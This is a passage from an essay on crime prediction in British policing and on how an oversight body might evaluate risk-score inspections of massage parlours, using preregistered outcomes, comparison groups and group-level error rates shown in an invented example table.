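Britain has nevertheless continued with crime prediction. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of it, and called for a ban. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could predict who would commit murder, which the ministry described as research only. That August the government announced £4 million for an interactive map to forecast where crime will happen, and said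 it wanted the map working across England and Wales by 2030. In a January 2026 white paper, it promised £115 million over three years for artificial intelligence in policing, including a national centre to test and spread the tools. The centre could ask each force for a comparison group before paying for a tool, which would avoid Kent's problem.

### What an oversight body should ask for

A city that uses risk scores should set up an oversight body that includes people who have worked in massage parlours and people from lawful massage businesses, and let it hire its own statistician. The agency should publish its goal before the first inspection. "Fighting trafficking" is too vague, because the agency could later count almost any closure as a success. "Fewer people selling sex under coercion in this county after two years" is much harder to measure, but it would at least require the agency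 to find a way to hear from workers.

The evaluation plan should name one main outcome, the comparison group and the date of the final count. An agency that waits for the results before choosing an outcome can pick the most favourable of closures, complaints, advertisements, arrests and prices. If the programme has no effect and the five measures are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change at the 5 percent level. The plan should be published in advance, and the results should be published even if they are disappointing.

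A city has little reason to pay to count parlours outside its border, and some reason not to, so a county or state agency should do the regional counts. The city's annual report should begin with the total number of parlours in the region. Neighbouring towns should also know when a crackdown will start, so that they can prepare to help workers who arrive.

Error rates for different groups can mislead if the agency reports only how often its inspections find something. In this invented city, inspectors choose parlours by score.

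| | Parlours with Asian names | Other parlours |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 60 | 25 |
| Found illicit | 24 | 10 |
| Share of inspections that found something | 40% | 40% |
| Lawful parlours inspected | 36 | 15 |
| All lawful parlours | 180 | 300 |
| Share of lawful parlours inspected | 20% | 5% |

A lawful parlour with an Asian name is four times as likely to be inspected as another lawful parlour, even though inspectors are equally successful in both groups. The agency could cite the equal success rates to argue that the scores treat the groups alike, so the body should ask for both the success rate and the share of lawful parlours inspected in each group. It can calculate the second only if the agency keeps inspecting some businesses at random. It should also ask for closures, arrests and successful appeals by group.

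Finally, the body should be able to stop the programme without the agency's consent. New York's hearing officers could tell the sheriff that he had closed the wrong shop, but they could not make him reopen it. Approval could expire after two years unless the body renews it, so the agency would have to show results to continue. The body should also be able to suspend inspections at once if workers report more violence or the tribunal keeps overturning closures.
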